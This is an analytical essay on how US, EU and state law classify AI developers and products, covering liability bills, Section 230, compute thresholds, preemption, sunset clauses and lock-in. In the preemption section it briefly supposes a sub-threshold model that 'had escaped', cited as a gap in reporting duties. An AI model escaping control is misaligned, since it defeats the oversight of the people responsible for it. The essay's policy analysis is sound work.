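In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed Section 230 immunity from claims involving a service's use or provision of generative AI. Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it that December. The bill was broader than the problem because it would have exposed the company in the table above to liability for correcting a user's spelling, and arguably a forum for using a generative tool somewhere in its operations.

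The AI LEAD Act, which Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define an AI system as a product and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers for defects such as unsafe design or a failure to warn. A company that deploys a system would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. Developers could not use contract terms to avoid liability. The bill would settle the argument that began with *Garcia*, at least for bodily injury, but judges would still have to decide whether libel or bad advice is a defect.

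Other proposals, including the Illinois bill on critical harms, would protect developers that meet certain conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced one of them, the RISE Act, in June 2025. It covers AI that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use in their work. A developer that published documents on how its system was designed, tested and meant to behave would be immune from suits over errors unless it was reckless. The professional would stay responsible to the patient or client. This works tolerably when the professional can check the system's answer, but a doctor may have no practical way to check a diagnostic system that outperforms doctors.

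The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, published on 20 March 2026, recommends barring states from holding a developer liable when someone else uses its model to break the law. This is reasonable when a fraudster uses a chatbot to write scam letters, and it resembles the usual rule that a toolmaker is not liable for a customer's crime. But, as Tran stresses in analysing the recommendation, a generated output comes from both the design and the user. A duty to build in a protocol for suicidal users clearly concerns design, but a duty to monitor misuse and adapt the safeguards could be described as regulating either design or third-party conduct. State legislators might therefore avoid the second duty for fear that a court would call it liability for a third party.

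Minnesota's law against "nudification" lets the state fine companies for nude images of real people that users create with their tools. A federal judge refused xAI's request to suspend the law while the company's lawsuit continues, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). A federal rule based on the framework could end such laws unless Congress wrote a broad enough exception for child protection or consumer law.

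### Europe's product rule and its search engine tier

The EU classified AI systems as products through legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, expressly covers software, and so AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone who suffers death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or loss of personal data can claim compensation without proving fault. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

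The directive treats supply chains much as the Florida judge did. If the software firm sells a health app built on another company's model, and a fault in the model injures a patient, the patient can claim the full amount from either company. A company that substantially modifies a product after its sale also becomes a manufacturer. This gives "modifier" a second meaning in EU law, unrelated to the compute thresholds for general-purpose models.

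Several parties in this account would still get nothing from it. The rejected job applicant could not claim because discrimination is not a listed kind of damage. The Munich publishers could not claim because they are companies, and only natural persons can. The Commission had proposed a companion directive to help people sue over AI under fault rules, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

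It is also unclear when a chatbot's bad advice counts as a defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a newspaper reader who had a toxic reaction after following a health column's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours. The court held that the wrong advice did not by itself make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that its answers are also information. But generating answers is what chatbot software does, whereas deleting the column would not make the newspaper any less safe as paper. This counterargument seems stronger, although the new directive also excludes mere information from its definition of a product, so the question will probably reach the court again.

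The Digital Services Act also raises the question of whether an AI developer is an intermediary. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the 45 million at which the act's strictest tier begins. In early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it as a very large search engine. The act defines a search engine as an intermediary service that may return results "in any format". The format wording helps the case for designation, but ChatGPT's search feature would also have to count as an intermediary service.

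The Commission could therefore treat ChatGPT's search feature as an intermediary to impose risk-assessment duties, while a court following Munich treated its answers as OpenAI's own words. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes liability as unclear and notes that courts took more than ten years to work out the rules for ordinary search engines. Both classifications could stand together, because the act concerns systemic risks and the claim concerns one false sentence. But OpenAI would have good reason to complain if it had an intermediary's duties without the protection.

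### How well the comparison with 1996 holds

Three positions have emerged on what American law should do next. Miers thinks it will eventually need a new immunity designed for generative AI and its mixed authorship. Opponents of any immunity see Section 230 as a warning, and *Developments in the Law — Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 survey in the Harvard Law Review, discusses the 1996 statute under the heading "A Cautionary Tale". Reason's article argues for leaving the question to judges, because the answer depends heavily on the application, the user's part and the safeguards.

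Some of the reasons behind Section 230 also apply to AI-generated answers. Nobody can check every answer before it appears. If a service gave a billion answers a day and one in a million falsely accused somebody, it would make a thousand false accusations daily. Fear of lawsuits can also make a company suppress harmless material. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to generate certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI for libel. This also kept ChatGPT from naming anyone else called Brian Hood.

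Section 230's immunity was tolerable because the victim of a libellous post can still sue its author, even if the author is hard to find. The comparison fails because when a chatbot invents the libel, the company is the only possible defendant. The company can also do more than a forum to prevent libel. Deleting a post doesn't stop the next user from posting another, whereas better training or a rule that the system must find a source before accusing anybody of a crime reduces errors in every later conversation.

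The case for a tailored immunity is therefore strongest when the user contributes most to the harmful output. Miers finds it hard to justify liability when a company has taken reasonable precautions and the user deliberately gets round them. A court applying a fault rule would probably reach the same result, so a statute would only help by getting the lawsuit dismissed early. That would matter a good deal to a small company or the maker of an open model. But courts can dismiss early only if the condition for immunity is simple, such as having published a safety document, and a company can meet a simple condition without being careful.

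The case against immunity is that it keeps courts from developing rules on liability. Because judges dismissed claims like Zeran's at the start, for two decades they rarely had to decide what a reasonable online service does after a warning. Liability for dangerous design began to develop only when the court in *Lemmon* allowed a claim to proceed. According to Tran, a witness at a March 2026 Senate hearing warned that Section 230, if left unchanged, could become a "meta law" that lets whoever moves fastest set the terms for AI. A new immunity would pose an even greater risk of this, since companies would build their products around it before anybody knew what harm it did.

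Judges applying existing law have distinguished between cases reasonably well so far. Seeborg used Section 230 as it stands to separate generated text from distributed text, and under *Walters* careful developers can win without immunity. The main weakness of this approach is that the most serious cases tend to settle. The families who sued Character.AI settled, and there is still no appeals court ruling on whether the app was a product.

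## Review clauses, sunsets and preemption: can a category be kept open to change?

Courts can refine a legal category only when somebody brings a case and sees it through to a ruling. Legislators have therefore begun to write AI statutes that provide for their own revision. Some statutes let an official change a threshold, or they require regular reports on whether the definitions still work. Others use a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

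### Who may change what

| Provision | Who can make the change | What can change | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Compute threshold, up or down | The threshold stays |
| EU AI Act, Article 112 | Parliament and the Council, after a Commission report | Any part of the Act | The Act stays |
| California SB 53 | Legislature, after yearly official recommendations | The three "frontier" definitions | The definitions stay |
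| FRONTIER Act, section 3(f) | A Commerce Department official | Compute, revenue and spending thresholds, upwards only | The thresholds stay |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Congress | Preemption of state laws, and independent audits | Both end after three years |

The EU has the most flexible of these tools. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it out of date. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission's power began in August 2024 and lasts five years. It renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal, and either can revoke it at any time. The power covers thresholds, benchmarks and indicators, but changing the meaning of "provider"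 would still take a full legislative procedure.

Article 112 of the 2024 Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to amend the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices. A report on the whole Act is due by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Digital Omnibus changed the Act three years before the first report was due, because companies and governments wanted more time. Organised groups can evidently get a law reopened without a scheduled review, so a review clause probably matters more to people like the rejected job applicant, who have nobody lobbying for them in Brussels.

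California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether and how to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The aim is to keep the terms referring to models and companies at the frontier. The department can only advise, so a change still needs a bill and the governor's signature. But its report will give legislators a workable alternative every year. If they repeatedly reject these alternatives because companies have adapted to the old definition, that would be good evidence of lock-in.

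### A threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill with three tiers of developer, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could "by regulation increase" the thresholds. Under the House text, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. The bill gives no power to reduce a threshold.

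*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), a study by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold improvement each year. At a threefold rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations when the bill becomes law would need about 1.1 × 10^25 at the first review two years later, and about 1.2 × 10^24 at the second review, four years after enactment.

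The halving time is uncertain, with a range of roughly 5 to 14 months. After two years, the same capability would need about 3.6 × 10^24 operations if the halving time is 5 months and 3 × 10^25 if it is 14, both well below the threshold. California's vetoed SB 1047 implied a price of $100 million for 10^26 operations. At that price, the middle case would cost about $11 million, which many start-ups could raise.

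A company that trained such a model would not have to report on it or give notice of serious incidents. The Secretary of Commerce also could not use the emergency power to suspend the model, because that power covers only frontier developers and their frontier models. The company's lower spending would have kept it out of the two upper tiers anyway, so lowering the compute threshold would restore only the lightest duties and the emergency power. Losing the emergency power is more serious, because it exists for models that pose an immediate danger.

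The bill's criteria fit badly with the one-way power. Under them, the Under Secretary must set each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold.

The sponsors have not explained why the power runs in only one direction. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes it as narrow and calibrated to reach developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. Rep. Scott Franklin comes closest to giving a reason in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), where he praises the bill for focusing on "the handful of companies" at the most advanced end. As more models pass 10^26 operations, the threshold will have to rise to keep the law limited to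 a handful of companies.

The threshold should rise as training runs grow if the law is meant to supervise whoever is at the frontier, but it should fall as training becomes more efficient if the law is meant to catch any model that could help someone build a weapon. The bill's criteria state the second aim, but its power to change the threshold serves only the first.

There are still reasonable arguments for the restriction. An official who could lower the threshold could place duties on companies that Congress never meant to regulate, and many people think only elected legislators should do that. A power to move the threshold in both directions could also lead to repeated reversals, as happened with broadband, where each new majority at the Federal Communications Commission reversed its predecessor's classification. Lowering the threshold may also become less necessary as defences improve.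 Once software makers have used a powerful model to find and fix their own flaws, a cheaper model with the same hacking ability does less damage. This argument is weaker for biological weapons, because people's vulnerabilities can't be fixed the way software flaws can.

But the restriction doesn't fully prevent policy reversals. An Under Secretary who wanted lighter rules could raise the threshold to 10^28, subject to the criteria and to a court's review. A successor might not be able to repeal that increase, because a repeal would lower the threshold and the bill authorises only increases. One administration could therefore exempt companies in a way that only Congress could undo.

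### How preemption came into the bill

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders were circulating similar language again in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress didn't pass it.

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that sought to curb state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. It also called for a legislative proposal to preempt state laws that conflict with the administration's policy, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting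 Some State AI Regulations*. A president cannot preempt state law by executive order alone, so the states' definitions stayed in force. The order criticised Colorado's 2024 act by name, and four months later the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against the act.

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to avoid a "fragmented patchwork" (quoted in Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan answered in June with a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but left states free to regulate how people use or deploy the models.

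### The category's second job

Most of the categories in this history determine who owes a duty. A preemption clause that uses the same terms also determines which government may impose one. The June draft would void state rules on the "development" side of the line for three years but leave those on the "deployment" side in place.

That line is hard to draw. *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, lists it among the questions the draft left open. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on a document from Trahan's office that partly answered the question. According to the document, the draft would have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, part of another California law on watermarks, and the frontier AI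 laws of California, New York and Illinois.

If a duty to describe training data counts as regulating development, the software firm could also have argued that Colorado's law on hiring tools was void where it makes the firm document the categories of data it used. Colorado could have replied that it was regulating a tool sold for hiring decisions, not the development of a model. Neither argument would have affected the retailer's duties to the applicant.

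Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turned the current floor on state AI laws "into a federal ceiling". Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had also objected to the breadth of the preemption. When the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, they narrowed the preemption to the catastrophic-risk subjects that the bill covers, and Public Knowledge now supports the bill, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

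The July version bars states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three fields:

- disclosure about catastrophic risk
- outside audits and verification of how developers manage that risk
- reporting of safety and security incidents

States would keep their generally applicable laws, rules for deployers and users, laws protecting minors, and control over their own purchasing. State attorneys general who opt in would receive reports and could sue for violations of the federal act, though states could no longer write such rules themselves.

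Section 9 has its own definition of "artificial intelligence developer", which covers any entity that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" a model for its own use or for others, unless it is solely a deployer. In the hiring example, the model company is a developer, and so is the software firm, because it fine-tunes the model. The retailer is a deployer, but it would no longer be solely a deployer if it fine-tuned an open model on its own past hiring decisions. None of this would affect the rejected applicant under the July text, because age bias in hiring is not a catastrophic risk, and states could still regulate both companies over it.

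The definition matters more for models below the compute threshold, because section 9 does not mention the threshold. Suppose a start-up trains a dangerous model with 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and a state wants to require a report on it. The state has a reasonable argument on the first two fields, because the bill defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk from a frontier developer's frontier model, and this model is not a frontier model. The third field more broadly covers incidents "involving an AI model". Under that plain wording, the state could not require the start-up to report that its model had escaped, and federal law would not require a report either.

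As training becomes more efficient, more models will fall into that gap. The Under Secretary couldn't close it by lowering the threshold, and states might not be allowed to fill it. A drafter could fix this by limiting section 9 to companies that owe the federal duties.

Preemption also gives more people a reason to defend the existing definition. Today, redefining "developer" affects the companies that would gain or lose duties. Under section 9, it would also shift power between Congress and fifty state governments, so governors, attorneys general and companies that sell in every state would have a reason to fight over the wording.

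A good argument for preemption is that a developer releases one model for the whole country, and fifty different reporting formats would take up engineers' time without making anyone safer. Trahan's office argued in June that the federal government could run transparency and audit rules better than the states. That is plausible for audits, which need inspectors with rare skills and access to secret material. But the three states with frontier laws all use the same definitions now, so the patchwork that preemption is meant to prevent is still fairly small.

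### After the November elections

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it in January 2027. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the new Democratic majorities to want stricter AI regulation, but notes that the president prefers a light touch and can veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so a federal law probably needs either many Republican votes or terms that the White House will accept. Preemption is the term it has requested most consistently.

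A rival proposal leaves out preemption. On 19 November 2026 Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" that states could exceed, and says it is built to adapt as the technology changes. Maloy, a Utah Republican, also wants room for her state's own safeguards, so the dispute over preemption doesn't follow party lines entirely.

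Under a federal floor, a state that thought 10^26 operations had become too high a threshold could adopt a lower one and test it on real companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, revising the category depends mostly on Congress. States have copied the threshold from one another so far, which weakens the argument that they would experiment. But Colorado rewrote its AI law within two years, while Congress passed nothing comparable.

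### What became of earlier temporary rules

The June draft would have given both its preemption clause and its audit requirement a three-year life. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, quotes Obernolte and Trahan as wanting AI policy that is "built to last". An expiry date is an odd fit with that goal, but putting one on both provisions makes sense as a bargain. Companies would have wanted Congress to renew the preemption, safety groups would have wanted it to renew the audits, and each would have needed the other's votes. The audits had to begin within a year and recur every six months, so Congress would have had about two years of audits to draw on. In July, the sponsors' FRONTIER Act narrowed the scope of the preemption but gave it no end date.

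Congress has tried a three-year preemption of state law for a new technology before. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access and discriminatory taxes on online commerce. Its leading sponsors were Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, who also wrote Section 230. The act created a commission to study internet taxation during the moratorium. The commission reported in 2000 but couldn't reach the two-thirds majority the act required for formal recommendations.

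The moratorium was meant to give legislators three years to think, but Congress extended it in 2001, 2004 and 2007, and later by a few months at a time in spending bills. Congress made the ban permanent in February 2016, after it had been temporary for seventeen years. States that had taxed internet access before 1998 could continue at first, but lost that right in 2020.

This looks like lock-in. After a few years, letting the ban lapse would have meant a new tax on millions of households' internet bills, and no member of Congress wanted the blame. The states that lost revenue had less support. But the renewals also gave Congress chances to revise the category. In 2004 and 2007 it rewrote the definition of "internet access", partly because some states were taxing the telephone-line part of DSL connections, while cable customers paid no equivalent tax.

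Evidence about sunset clauses in general is similarly mixed. Between 1976 and 1981 about three dozen American states passed laws that would close agencies unless legislators renewed them. A 1982 survey by Common Cause, a citizens' lobby, found that the states had ended roughly one in five of the agencies they reviewed and changed about a third. The agencies they closed were mostly small or inactive. Kearney (1990), in *Public Administration Review*, found that about a dozen of the states had since repealed or suspended their sunset laws, partly because the reviews took so much time.

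Congress's record shows that a law's survival can depend heavily on whether its supporters or its opponents have to win a vote. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave sixteen surveillance powers an end date, and in 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent. The other two, along with a related power from 2004, lapsed in March 2020 when the House, the Senate and the president couldn't agree on terms. The federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004 after ten years. A more recent case is a 2015 law that protects companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats. Roll Call reports that objections to the federal cybersecurity agency, a separate matter, have helped to hold up the law's long-term renewal.

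An end date therefore forces a vote but not necessarily a review. It favours the side that is content for the rule to lapse, since that side only has to prevent agreement. For a preemption clause, that side is the states. For an audit requirement, it is the audited companies, unless Congress ties the two provisions together, as the June draft might have done.

### Could early choices last for centuries?

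*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people can, would make extreme lock-in technically feasible. Institutions usually change because their members die, their successors want different things and people no longer agree on what the founders meant. An institution run by AI systems could avoid all three by storing its goals digitally, with copies and error correction, and keeping systems that interpret those goals the same way indefinitely. If it also faced no outside rival strong enough to overturn it, the paper argues, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer.

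In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill uses similar mechanisms to answer the objection that the effects of present choices always fade over time. He adds, for example, that people may live much longer and that the designers of future AI systems will choose the values of later generations of minds. He thinks the coming decades could settle much about the very long run.

These arguments concern what a dominant and determined institution could do, and nobody proposes to enforce SB 53 with large numbers of AI systems. They matter for legal categories mainly because of interpretation. The law often changes without any amendment, as when courts applied product liability to software. If regulators came to rely on AI systems that applied each definition exactly as its drafters intended, there would be less room for this kind of change. A mistaken category would then last until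 a legislature repealed it, and the companies it favoured could still oppose the repeal.

Over the next few decades, early legal categories for AI developers seem at least as likely to change as to lock in. Rapid technical change makes them obsolete sooner, as the compute threshold already shows, and a definition that no longer identifies the relevant developers is easy to abandon. AI also makes switching easier. The typists in David's account of the QWERTY keyboard had to retrain to change layouts, but a language model can find every statute that borrows a definition, draft the amendments and rewrite a company's contracts within hours. That would weaken several of the mechanisms that hold categories in place. It would do less to reduce political resistance, since a firm with an exemption would have as much reason to defend it as before.

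The two predictions can both be true at different times. Categories may change quickly while the technology is changing, and those in force when it settles may then last a long time. If so, the power to revise a definition matters more than a legislature's first definition.

### Acting early or waiting

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can still change its course but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so embedded that control is slow and expensive.

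Advocates of waiting stress how little lawmakers know early on. Nobody knew in 2023 how much a model's ability would come to depend on reasoning after training, and a threshold written that year does not account for it. A bad definition also takes effort to remove. Advocates of early action stress that rules become harder to change once people depend on them, as companies came to depend on Section 230 for having no duty to act on notice. A legislature that waits is also choosing an arrangement that people will adapt to.

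The disagreement is about how hard the law is to revise, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a legislature must choose between two definitions and has an even chance of picking the better one. It will take two years to learn which is better, and having either in force meanwhile would prevent 5 units of harm a year. Waiting therefore allows 10 units of harm. Acting now avoids that harm, but if the guess is wrong, the legislature must switch definitions. On average, acting early is better whenever the burden of switching, measured in the same units, is less than 20. An easy and reliable way to revise the law therefore strengthens the case for passing it early, and supporters of early rules have the most reason to care about revision clauses.

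Since errors are certain, Collingridge recommended choosing policies whose mistakes people can detect quickly and correct easily. China's agencies came close to this when they issued "interim" measures that they could rewrite without a legislature, though newer rules now rely on the old definitions. In the EU, the Commission can change a numerical threshold through delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can veto.

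The upward-only threshold fails Collingridge's test if it is set too high. An official can raise it within months if 10^26 operations proves too low, but Congress has to pass a new law to lower it. Congress could replace the word "increase" in section 3(f) with "adjust" and require a longer notice period, or a vote, before any reduction. That change would cause almost no disruption now, because the bill has to start again in January and no company has yet organised its business around it.
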